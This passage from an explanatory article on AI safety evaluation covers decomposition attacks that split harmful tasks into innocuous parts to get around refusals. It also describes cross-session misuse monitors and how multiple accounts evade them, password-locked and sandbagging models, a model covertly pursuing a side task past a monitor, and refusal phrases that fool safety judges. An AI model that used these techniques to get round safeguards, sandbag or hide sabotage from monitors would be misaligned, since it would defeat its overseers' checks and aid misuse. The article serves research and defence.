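Decomposition, or asking a question in parts, had the biggest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, which also refused the most. It made little difference on o3-mini, which answered most questions anyway.

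GPT-5 scored 1.3% when asked directly and 45.3% or 50.6% through parts, depending on the version. It's tempting to call the difference of up to 49 points the uplift, but most of the 1.3% figure reflects refusals, which count as wrong answers. Guessing would have scored 25%. The right comparison is with the weak model, which scored close to guessing when it worked alone. That gives

45.3 − 25 ≈ 20 points, and 50.6 − 25 ≈ 26 points

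In a stricter comparison, the weak model split up the questions and answered all the parts itself, scoring 28% to 33%. GPT-5 therefore contributed between 12 and 23 points, which is still a large gain but less than half of 49 points.

The uplift also depends on which weak model the attacker has. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with stronger open-weight models, GPT-5 added 10 points to Qwen2.5-72B's solo score of 68% and nothing to Qwen3-235B's 73%. A Qwen3 model had helped set the answer key, which may have raised Qwen3-235B's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro still added 12 points to Qwen3-235B. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points from GPT-5, but part of that gain came from getting around Llama's own refusals to answer some of the questions. The uplift can therefore shrink as freely available models improve, even if the strong model stays the same.

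Harmless answers from a safeguarded model can also raise a weaker model's own ability at harmful tasks. In tests on hazardous chemistry, these answers closed about 40% of the gap in ability between an open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model.

### Why GPT-5 answered about half of the parts

GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the separate questions but only about 1% of the originals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0% of the separate questions. The researchers say models answer more of these because a direct question is obviously harmful, while many of the separate questions look like ordinary biology questions. Among the models they tested, decomposition succeeded more often with those that answered more of the separate questions.

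Activations in an open-weight Llama model support this. Activations for jailbreak prompts were mostly close to those for the refused questions, while activations for the separate questions were mostly close to those for harmless ones, especially when the researchers split a task into more parts. In the role-play jailbreaks that Chowdhury and colleagues studied, by contrast, the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but did not act on the difference. When a task is split up, each prompt may contain little harm for the model to detect.

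GPT-5 may have refused the other half because the weak model, which wrote the parts, probably left some of them close to the forbidden question. GPT-5 may also be more likely to refuse on some biological subjects, whatever the question. Although its refusals blocked many of the parts, the attacker still got almost half of the original questions right. The multiple-choice format helped, because ruling out two of the four options raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%. Someone who needed complete instructions would lose more from each missing part.

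When the researchers split harmless questions that a model would have answered whole, its accuracy fell, so the extra requests do not explain the gain. This loss of accuracy resembles the jailbreak tax, and splitting helps an attacker only when the model would refuse the whole question.

With 50 questions, a score near 50% could easily have been 14 points higher or lower on a different sample. The answer key consists of answers that several strong models agreed on, so a mistake they all made would be scored as correct. Because the third filter removed questions that weak models could answer, the uplift was measured on unusually hard questions and would be smaller on a typical set.

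The gains in cybersecurity were much smaller, partly because models refused fewer of those questions when asked directly. Longer tasks may leave more room for uplift. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult security exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% when it directed several copies of the stronger GPT-5.2, each of which saw only a small piece of the work. The test did not require GPT-5.2 to refuse the whole task, so the result shows uplift but does not show that splitting the work got past refusals.

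### Agents and newer models

An agent can use software, so a harmful task can be split into actions as well as questions. Each action changes files or records, and the changes add up without anyone having to combine written answers. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench to test this, using 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace, such as data theft, fraud and tampering with records. The agents received each task either whole or as a series of about six instructions, and in the series they had no memory of earlier instructions.

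| Agents | Refused whole task | Refused any part | Full success, whole | Full success, in parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 88–96% | 6–17% | at most 2.8% | 43–68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with refusals removed | 0% | not tested | 0% | not tested |

The weak Llama model never refused and never completed a task, so willingness alone was not enough to complete the tasks. Split tasks usually failed because the agent made a mistake. Refusals accounted for 3% to 32% of the failures, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking.

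Some of the rise in success comes from better planning rather than from getting around refusals. Another model had divided the work into simple steps, which makes a task easier for any agent. Qwen3-Coder's success doubled even though it seldom refused the whole tasks. The weak Llama model attempted only whole tasks, so we don't know how many it could have completed with the same plan, which makes the misuse uplift hard to calculate. The test is also weighted towards record tampering and financial crime, which make up nearly half of the tasks.

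Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, separated the effect of splitting a harmful task into parts from the effect of preventing the model from seeing those parts together. They gave nine recent models the same parts in three ways, and counted a run as a success if it produced at least half of what the task required. The success rate was 18.7% when all the parts were in one message, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures in each successive setup.

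The plan was the same each time, so the rise suggests that models refuse more when it is clear how the parts fit together. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 gave about the same results however the parts arrived. The study covered only two kinds of harm, and its 20 runs for each combination of model, task and method are too few to rank the models.

### Would a perfectly aligned model answer too?

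Even a perfectly behaved model would answer harmless questions, and some of those answers would help someone do harm. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that attackers can exploit current systems "by using them as they are designed". On this view, decomposition shows that a model is generally competent, not that refusal training has failed.

The objection is strongest for the coding experiment, where Claude wrote ordinary code and the weak model did everything harmful. If Anthropic had deleted Claude's knowledge of how to attack computers, the combination might have worked just as well, as long as Claude could still program. We can therefore learn almost nothing from this experiment about whether refusal training removes dangerous capabilities.

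The biology results are more informative. GPT-5's answers helped the weak model with questions it usually got wrong, so GPT-5 must still have had relevant knowledge that the weak model lacked. This is evidence that refusal training did not delete that knowledge, but it may be ordinary biology that GPT-5 should have. The experiment does not separate dangerous knowledge from the general knowledge it depends on.

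In DecompBench, the objection depends on whether the parts were harmless. Three separate safety classifiers, shown one part at a time, labelled about 97% of them benign, and people who checked 150 parts agreed with the classifiers at least 94% of the time. But sometimes the method only kept a harmful detail out of the text of the instruction that used it. An agent that inspected what it was handling more carefully could have noticed some of these cases, and a perfectly aligned agent should have refused them. The benchmark doesn't report how many such cases there were.

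Isak and Dressman's comparison suggests that the main problem is missing information. Many models refused more when they could see all the parts, so training had taught them to recognise at least some of these plans. In a fresh session, a model sees only one innocent-looking request. More refusal training could make it refuse more of these requests, but students, programmers and laboratory staff make the same ones every day. Safe-completion training has the same limit, because each answer is acceptable by itself.

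This evidence shows that a model can refuse every harmful request in a test and still provide misuse uplift, though most of it does not show refusal training failing at its intended job. Preventing harm requires judging requests together. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers need new definitions of safety, and that they should keep retesting a model after its release because every new model creates new combinations.

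### Judging requests together

A model that has no memory of earlier conversations can't make that judgement, but the company running it can use a separate monitor that looks across conversations. Brown and colleagues tested whether a user's history helps. They report AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a harmful case higher than a harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1.

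An existing safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, scored 0.60 on single requests from split tasks and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89. The researchers then collected up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's history and judged them together. The trained classifier's score on split tasks rose only slightly, to 0.79. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86, so a more capable monitor seems to make better use of the history.

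A monitor with an AUC of 0.86 can still raise many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 90% of harmful users, only 13% to 19% of its flags were correct. However, it still worked when attackers hid their requests among thousands of harmless ones, whereas a monitor that judged each request separately became almost useless, with less than 1% of its flags correct.

Isak and Dressman's monitor, also called Magnet, tracks what users have obtained rather than what they say they want. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. The monitor checks every session for those components, adds any it finds to a permanent list for that user, and raises a flag when the list covers enough of an attack. In Isak and Dressman's test, a monitor that judged sessions separately found 44.6% of the harmful cases, while Magnet found 75.0%. Another method, which gave a model the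 20 most suspicious messages from the user's whole history, found 72.0%, so most of the improvement came from pooling sessions rather than from the particular way of pooling them.

Magnet's published scores imply that about 95% of its flags were correct, but the test set was balanced between harmful and harmless cases. In real traffic, where harmful users are rare, a much larger share of the flags would be wrong. The list of components also never shrinks, so a computer security teacher might collect enough ordinary ones over several years to look like an attacker. Magnet can also detect only the attacks its experts thought of.

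An attacker can get around any monitor of this kind by opening several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues therefore grouped similar requests from all users and had a language model examine the suspicious groups. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to 1, their monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly refusing a request in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false-alarm rate caught 55%. At 10 to 1, their monitor caught 81% to 87%. The researchers say it "helps to catch but does not solve" the problem.

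On a busy service, even a rate of 1.47% would interrupt many honest users. The company could interrupt fewer of them by having staff review past activity before blocking anyone, although by then an attack may have succeeded. Anthropic has identified a real attack by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. In that case, described by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets and split the work into small tasks that looked like defensive security.

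Even a monitor with access to everything often flags harm at the wrong time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on more than a thousand conversations with agents, half of which split a harmful task into parts. Most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the harmful conversations while flagging no more than 10% of the harmless ones. The first flag counted as well timed if it came after the agent had committed to something harmful but before it had carried out the overall goal. The best monitor met this standard in only about half of the harmful conversations. Most of the badly timed flags were early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

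Monitors also mistook harmful requests for harmful actions. When the agent prevented harm by refusing at the first harmful step, most of the models tested as monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations. A company that counted those flags as misuse would overestimate how much harm its model was doing. Results on real traffic could differ considerably, because the benchmark covers single conversations rather than a user's whole history, and one model wrote nearly all of the agents' replies. Pramod and colleagues also point out that monitoring is a form of surveillance, and that its mistakes affect people who have done nothing wrong.

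Even better monitors would have limits. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) proves that when a service can't link requests to the people who made them, and honest requests arrive the same way, stronger protection must block more honest users. Companies could make linking easier by checking identities, as banks do. But an attacker can also divide a task among several companies' models, so no company has the full history, and can privately run an open-weight model for the parts that any monitor would notice.

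## How is the capability behind refusals measured?

To measure what a refusing model can do, a tester has to get it to attempt the task. A developer can test a copy of the model that doesn't refuse. Outside testers seldom have such a copy, so they either score the model with its refusals in place or remove the refusals themselves, which usually requires an open-weight model. These approaches can give very different scores for the same model.

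### Testing a copy that doesn't refuse

Anthropic published a system card, a report on its pre-release testing, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Because the two models share parameters, one set of capability tests covers both. Refusals tended to lower scores on several biology tests, so Anthropic took some results from a helpful-only snapshot, a copy saved earlier in training.

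On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. On two long planning tasks in virology it scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. It did much worse on a test about the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, meeting every criterion for only one of ten targets. Anthropic doubts that the automatic grading of this test reflects real-world success and plans to stop using it.

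Anthropic also sent the model clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. For these it used the finished model, with its refusal training but without the classifiers that surround it in public use. With no system prompt, 94.67% of the answers were harmless. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its claude.ai website, which includes safety instructions, 99.53% were. The table converts these figures into violation rates and sets them beside the virology scores for three recent models:

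| Model | Violation rate, no system prompt | Violation rate, claude.ai | Virology score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0.58 |
| Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.59 |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.55 |

The system prompt cut the newest model's violation rate by more than 90%, but it can't have removed any knowledge, because the parameters stayed the same. The violation rates also don't help predict the virology scores. Fable 5.1 had the highest violation rate without a system prompt, mostly because of requests about illegal drugs. It tended to decline the explicit request and then give related details, often while discouraging drug use, and Anthropic's graders deliberately marked such answers strictly.

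Anthropic isn't consistent about which version of the model produced the biology scores. Its results summary lists the final version for every test, but its methods description lists the earlier helpful-only snapshot for several of them. This could matter because the snapshot may be weaker than the finished model. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said it had not directly compared the helpful-only version with the final one, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

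Some tests avoid the problem by using a harmless task that needs similar skills, which the finished model has no reason to refuse. In one exercise, pairs of one biologist and one expert in using language models planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three pairs with a general biologist outperformed all three pairs with a plant disease specialist, which suggested that the model had made up for the generalists' missing expertise. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the pairs with specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of pair apart. Five or six pairs are too few to measure a difference between models. It is also uncertain how well skill at protecting a crop predicts skill at causing harm.

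The newer models haven't changed this picture much. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its chemical and biological tests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model with two levels of safeguards, like their predecessors. Mowshowitz's review of the new system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes results from two planning exercises in which a total of 27 of 32 participants thought they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, but asks what score would have crossed it and doubts that these methods would detect a dangerous model in advance.

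### Two scores for the same model

Outside testers could get Fable 5's own answers only to requests that its classifiers did not flag. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests, but testers who connected through the programming interface got a refusal unless they switched on the same fallback. Those who switched it on had to decide whether to count Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable 5's score.

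Two testing companies scored Fable 5's refusals differently, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers from Opus 4.8, which were used for about 8% of its tasks, and published a blended score. Vals AI published two scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers included, which put it in second place, and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, which put it in 94th.

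Neither figure is Fable 5's own accuracy, but together they narrow it down. Opus 4.8's answers added

93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62 points

so the safeguards must have diverted at least 37.62% of the questions. They can't have diverted more than 44.44%, because Fable 5 answered at least the 55.56% that it got right. It therefore answered between 55.56% and 62.38% of the test, and its accuracy on that part was at least

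55.56 / 62.38 = 89%

Fable 5's accuracy on the whole test could be anywhere from 55.56%, if it would have failed every diverted question, to 100%. The low end is very unlikely, because Opus 4.8 must have got at least 85% of the diverted questions right and Fable 5 is generally the stronger model. Someone who saw only the 55.56% might conclude that Fable 5 was mediocre at science, when the classifiers had blocked about two questions in five.

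Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. Few tasks in the index seem to have triggered the classifiers, so the average barely reflected their effect. The company found that nearly all questions were refused in biology and cybersecurity, the subjects where people most want to know what the model can do.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, reports a separate score for the tasks that Fable 5 finished without help from Opus 4.8. It passed 22.8% of them. This score measures Fable 5 alone, but only on tasks that the classifiers didn't flag as dangerous, so it can't be extended to the dangerous ones. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, would have been the better model to test, but the testers couldn't use it because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

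Scores measured with the safeguards on can also go out of date. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes running the same 542 biology prompts on many models at regular intervals. The prompts range from ordinary biology to topics that SecureBio thinks should be restricted. Over about a month in autumn 2026, most models' results were steady, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to about 57%. A change in the safeguards is a more likely cause than a sudden gain in knowledge. A tester who had counted refusals as failures might have reported that the model had become much better at biology.

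*Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that a score measured without the safeguards describes a version of Fable 5 that the public can't use. Customers therefore have good reason to prefer the score with refusals. Anyone assessing the danger needs the score without safeguards, because someone who gets past the safeguards or steals the model's parameters gets the ability they blocked. A developer needs both scores to know how much difference its safeguards make.

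### The safety gap

Outsiders can test an open-weight model both with its safeguards and after removing them. FAR.AI built software for this in 2025 and described it in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*. The safety gap is the difference between what a model does with its safeguards and what it can do without them.

The toolkit removes refusals in two ways. One is to fine-tune the model to answer instead of refusing. The other, which FAR.AI adapted from Arditi and colleagues, is to suppress the activations associated with refusal. The toolkit then tests the original and altered models on their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, how often they comply with dangerous requests, and the general quality of their writing. The writing test checks whether removing refusals has damaged the model, because a model that complies with everything but writes nonsense would otherwise look more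 dangerous than it is.

FAR.AI tried the toolkit on five Llama 3 models, with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry from WMDP, a public benchmark. To measure compliance, it took the questions that a safety classifier flagged as dangerous and rewrote them as open-ended questions. Larger models got more of the multiple-choice questions right, and removing the safeguards left their knowledge intact. The original models tended to refuse the open-ended questions, while the models without safeguards mostly complied. This change was especially large in the bigger models.

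FAR.AI combined the two measurements into one:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

This figure grew considerably with model size once the safeguards were gone, so the safety gap widened. That doesn't necessarily mean that refusal training works less well on larger models. Suppose that it works equally well on a small model and a large one, and that removing it is equally easy:

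| | Accuracy | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product before | Product after | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | 30% | 5% | 90% | 1.5% | 27% | 25.5 points |
| Large model | 70% | 5% | 90% | 3.5% | 63% | 59.5 points |

In this invented example, the large model's gap is more than twice as wide as the small model's, entirely because the large model knows more chemistry. Both models have the same 5% violation rate before anyone removes the refusals, so that rate would not reveal the difference.

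The product of accuracy and compliance is a flawed measure of danger. A model that knew no chemistry but always complied would still score about 25% by guessing. The two figures also come from different forms of the questions, and recognising a correct answer among four is easier than writing one. Multiplying the averages ignores this difference, as well as the possibility that a model knows less about the questions it refuses than about the rest. Grading the written answers for correctness would be a better test if graders could reliably spot false ones.

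The toolkit has only two methods of removing refusals and uses small sets of questions. FAR.AI warns that broader data might give different results. When FAR.AI published the toolkit, it had tested the fine-tuning part on models of up to 70 billion parameters. A stronger method might find more ability in the same models, so the measured gap could be too small.

### Testing the methods on models with a hidden ability

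When a tester fails to draw out an ability, it is hard to tell whether the method was too weak or the model never had the ability. Researchers can test a method's reliability by trying it on a model that they know has a hidden ability.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models. They started with a capable model and trained it to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password. When the password was missing, they trained it to imitate the answers of a much weaker model. The finished model then looked weak to anyone who didn't know the password. The researchers could measure its real ability by supplying the password, and then see how much of that ability each method recovered without it. One way to express the result is

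share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a locked model scored 10% without the password and 50% with it, a method that raised the score without the password to 42% would have recovered (42 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 80% of the hidden ability. Testers can't do this calculation for an ordinary model because they don't know what it would score using its full ability.

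A password-locked model gives poor answers as if it could do no better, which makes it a harder case than a model that openly refuses. Even so, fine-tuning on a few good worked answers was often enough to recover its full ability. Training on one kind of task could also unlock others, even when the researchers had locked those with a different password. Evaluators might therefore be able to unlock a model with harmless examples and then test it for dangerous abilities, without anyone having to write correct answers to harmful questions. However, the separate locks came from similar training, which might have made them easier to open together.

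Good worked answers aren't always available, particularly if the model is better at the task than the people testing it. So Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the tester only has to score the model's own attempts. This often worked too, but they considered it less reliable. Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more frequent, and a locked model that almost never succeeds by accident gives it few successes to reinforce.

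The locks in this study may have been unusually easy to undo because they were created by a short period of training. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) made a stronger lock with circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts the model's internal representations when the password is missing. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering (adding a chosen direction to the model's activations as it runs) as ways to get past it.

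On multiple-choice questions, careful prompting recovered the hidden ability from both the ordinary and the stronger locks, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning could recover the ability behind the stronger lock. A tester who relied on prompting would have got the right result on the multiple-choice questions but badly underestimated the same kind of model on the programming task. The ability may be easier to recover on multiple-choice questions because the model only has to pick an answer, whereas a program fails if any important part is wrong. Hofstätter and colleagues found that combining methods helped, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

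Steering failed here, although Arditi and colleagues could switch off refusals by suppressing one direction. Researchers can find that direction by comparing harmful prompts, which the model visibly refuses, with harmless ones. Bad answers caused by disrupted representations have no such simple opposite. Steering that works well on refusals could therefore miss an ability hidden in another way.

The testers in these studies also had the advantage of knowing which models had hidden capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute removed that advantage in December 2025 in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team fine-tuned five models, some of which sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed on tests, under certain conditions. A blue team then tried to identify the models that did this.

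The blue team could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging. Methods that examined only the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model convincingly. Fine-tuning was much better at recovering the hidden ability, and a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models to full performance every time. However, fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models as well, so a rise in score was poor evidence that a model had been hiding an ability.

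That last problem matters less for measuring capability than for catching sandbaggers. One worked answer is hardly enough to teach a model a subject, but it can show the model what format to use or how much detail the grader wants. An honest model that improves for this reason had more ability than its first score suggested. The institute advised developers to train models on examples of the test task before trusting the result, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

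These experiments only indirectly support the idea that refusals block access to abilities without removing them. They show that a model can be trained to give bad answers and keep the ability to give good ones. Ordinary refusal training has a different aim and uses different examples, so researchers still have to test on ordinary models whether it leaves an ability intact. The experiments are more useful as a guide to which methods to use in that test. The researchers also chose what to hide and how, and an ability that became hidden during normal training might be harder to recover.

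### Why a score is a lower bound

If a model completes a task under fair conditions, it can do the task. If it fails, it may still be able to do it with a better prompt, more time or different training. For any set of methods that testers have tried,

true ability ≥ best score found so far

and a new method can only raise the right-hand side. Refusals are the most obvious reason for the two sides to differ, but they are far from the only one.

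A test can underestimate a model's capability even when the model doesn't refuse. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could secretly carry out a harmful side task while working on an ordinary one. A second model monitored the work, including Mythos 5's written reasoning. Mythos 5 attempted the side task nearly every time, but its success rate was close to zero because it mentioned the task in its reasoning, despite instructions not to, and was almost always caught. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the monitor, the success rate was 14.4%. With the reasoning visible, the rate rose to 9.2% after an automated search found better instructions, which suggests that the original result reflected carelessness more than a lack of ability.

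For this test, the researchers also tried fine-tuning the model on examples of successful secret work from a different set of tasks. Fine-tuning helped less than the improved instructions, and it made the model decline the side task more often. Hofstätter and colleagues found the reverse for programming, so no single method is always best. Fine-tuning on examples close to the test, as the UK institute recommends, might have done better, but Anthropic wanted to keep the test tasks out of training.

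Smaller problems can also lower a score. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of Anthropic's virology planning tasks, slightly below the 0.82 of the older Opus 4.7. The newer model's answers were typically shorter and often skipped small steps that earned marks, and Anthropic did not believe that the model had become less capable. Anthropic also found that errors in how its tests ran software tools had slightly affected some of its earlier scores for Opus 4.8. Participants in the planning exercises with Mythos 5.2 had more serious problems of this kind. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic attributes these problems to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model.

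The skill of the person asking also affects the result. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts rate how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 (no more than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The chemists had access to the same kind of model, but they may have had different standards or asked about different things. Scientists at Anthropic who also tried it found they needed their own expertise to ask questions that got useful answers. A panel that asked better questions would probably have given higher ratings.

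Some tests are too easy to show the limit of a model's ability. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 to measure how well it could run a covert influence campaign against simulated people. The score fell within the range associated with one of the company's risk thresholds, but strong models now score so high that the test does not distinguish them well. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly for this reason and partly because simulated people may be easier to fool than real ones.

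A score is a lower bound on a model's ability at the test, provided that the test is fair. The simulated audience is one example of how a score can be too high. Lucky guesses, questions whose answers were in the training data, and answers that came from another model, as in the blended scores for Fable 5, can also raise it. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. Testers can check for that by giving the same training to a similar model that is known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the training has taught the ability, and the result is little evidence of what the first model knew beforehand. Even a score from a fair test may be neither a lower nor an upper bound on the harm someone could do in practice.

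### How removing refusals can change the score

A helpful-only model seems to avoid most of these problems, because the developer has removed the refusals from the model itself. But Anthropic observed that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks that were harmful or could be misused.

Anthropic had looked into this more closely for Mythos 5. Another Claude model read 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, including 1,700 from the helpful-only version's biology tests. It flagged nine, which researchers then reviewed. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing and then did the task. In two more, its written reasoning showed that it intended not to try too hard at the most harmful part, although this may not have made its answers worse. The ninth was about something unrelated.

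Anthropic found hesitation in eight of 1,700 transcripts, or about 0.5%. Holding back on a question can lose at most the credit for that question, so this hesitation could have lowered the average result by at most half a percentage point if scores run from 0 to 100. Anthropic gives other reasons not to worry, including that its most important conclusions rest largely on tests that aren't particularly harmful. But the check relied on what the model wrote, and the UK institute's game had shown that a model can underperform without any obvious sign in its answers. Neither the half-point limit nor a review of transcripts would account for such cases. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic did a similar review of 500 transcripts from the helpful-only version and saw no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results.

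Removing refusals may also make a model worse at the task. Testers of the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 complained that it was too optimistic. It reassured them about practical obstacles until they objected, and some of the quantities it gave were guesses. Testers who knew the subject tended to catch these mistakes, while others carried them forward. Anthropic saw the same faults in versions with normal training, but thinks they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only one. A model that has learned to go along with every request might well be less likely to tell users that their plan won't work. If so, the released model would give better advice than the helpful-only version to anyone who got past its refusals, and a test of the helpful-only version would underestimate the danger.

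Outside testers have less precise methods. Suppressing refusals can impair a reasoning model, and jailbreaks can also reduce a model's performance, an effect called the jailbreak tax. A low score on dangerous questions may therefore come from the method used to bypass refusals rather than from a lack of knowledge.

A harmless test of similar difficulty can help to separate these explanations. Suppose that a model scores 80% on ordinary chemistry before the treatment and 60% afterwards, and that the treated model scores 45% on dangerous chemistry. The treatment has cost it a quarter of its accuracy on the ordinary questions. If the cost is proportionally the same on the dangerous ones, an undamaged model would score about

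45 / (60 / 80) = 60%

The correction is rough because the treatment may affect the two subjects differently. Suppressing refusals might harm performance more on or near the subjects the model learned to refuse, in which case even the corrected score would be too low. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by using several methods likely to do different kinds of damage. If fine-tuning, suppressing refusals and testing a helpful-only version all produce about the same score, that score probably reflects what the model can do. If one method produces a much higher score than the others, and the tester has ruled out luck and the possibility that the method taught the model the material, the highest score is the best estimate.

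## Why can a low violation rate mislead?

A violation rate doesn't measure what a model could do if its refusals failed, so Models A and B in the earlier example could have the same score and very different abilities. It can also measure willingness poorly, because it depends on which prompts the testers send, how they grade the answers and how many times they ask.

### Prompts that don't test the safeguards

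To show that refusals prevent harm, testers need questions that the model would refuse and that an attacker could not easily answer without it. Brown and colleagues found that two popular test sets lacked such questions. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused less than 0.1% of the questions in WMDP, one of the two. Most WMDP questions are close to dangerous subjects but don't break a provider's rules. WMDP can therefore measure what a model knows, but not how well its safeguards work.

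HarmBench, a set of openly harmful requests, has a different weakness. With a simple jailbreak, most models scored above 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime requests, including relatively weak models. If a model that anyone can download does that well, a stronger model's refusals do little to stop an attacker. The scores reflect how specific and convincing the answers were, not whether they were correct, so the weak models may have been less useful than their scores suggest.

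These test sets are also worded unusually. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that HarmBench and an older set, AdvBench, contain far more openly alarming words and phrases than real attackers would use. Even unskilled attackers rarely name the crime they are planning. A model that had learned to refuse mainly because of such words would get a very low violation rate but might answer the same request in plainer language. Brown and colleagues describe a bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The attacker had asked ChatGPT separate factual questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A test made of explicit requests would not include questions like these.

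Most test sets also contain only one version of each request. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared five models on five forms of request, in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. It argues that tests using only one standard form underestimate how much a model's safety depends on wording.

The overall refusal rate also depends on the mix of subjects in the test. In the terrorism pilot, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives and a third of those about edged weapons. At those rates, a test with nine explosives requests for every one about edged weapons would give an overall refusal rate of about 75%. With the proportions reversed, the same models would refuse about 38%.

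### Refusals that turn into answers

A quick way to count refusals is to look at how each answer begins, but this works only if a model that starts to refuse keeps refusing.

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, on 300 harmful examples. They then gave it 110 harmful requests and measured the probability that its response would open with a refusal. For 68 requests, that probability was between 60% and 90%, yet the model still produced harmful content for 52 of them (76%). The rate was only slightly lower when the probability was above 90%, with harmful content for 22 of 32 requests (69%).

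By contrast, the base models that Qi and colleagues tested almost never gave harmful content when their replies had to begin with an apology. Fine-tuning on harmful examples seems to have left the opening largely in place but broken its link to the rest of the answer. A tester who checked only the first few words would have missed most of the damage.

Tian and colleagues deliberately made this model harmful, so their figures don't describe ordinary released models. But ordinary models can also warn of a danger and then supply the content, as 15% of responses did in the terrorism pilot.

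### Errors by automatic judges

A refusal phrase can also mislead the language models that testers use as judges, including classifiers trained for the job.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added a one-sentence refusal to the start of 282 answers labelled as harmful, leaving the rest of each answer unchanged. A classifier called WildGuard had flagged 67% of the original answers as harmful. Adding an apology followed by a refusal changed its classification to harmless on 38% of the 282, so it still caught only about 30%. Adding sentences that were not refusals changed its classification on less than 1%.

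The cause is probably WildGuard's training data. It contained 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless, so the classifier could learn to treat the refusal phrase as a sign of safety. Two classifiers trained on data with more varied safe answers changed their verdicts on only about 5% of the answers, not much more than for the other sentences. The researchers added the refusals artificially, so the effect on answers that models write themselves could be larger or smaller.

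A judge's errors affect the violation rate like this:

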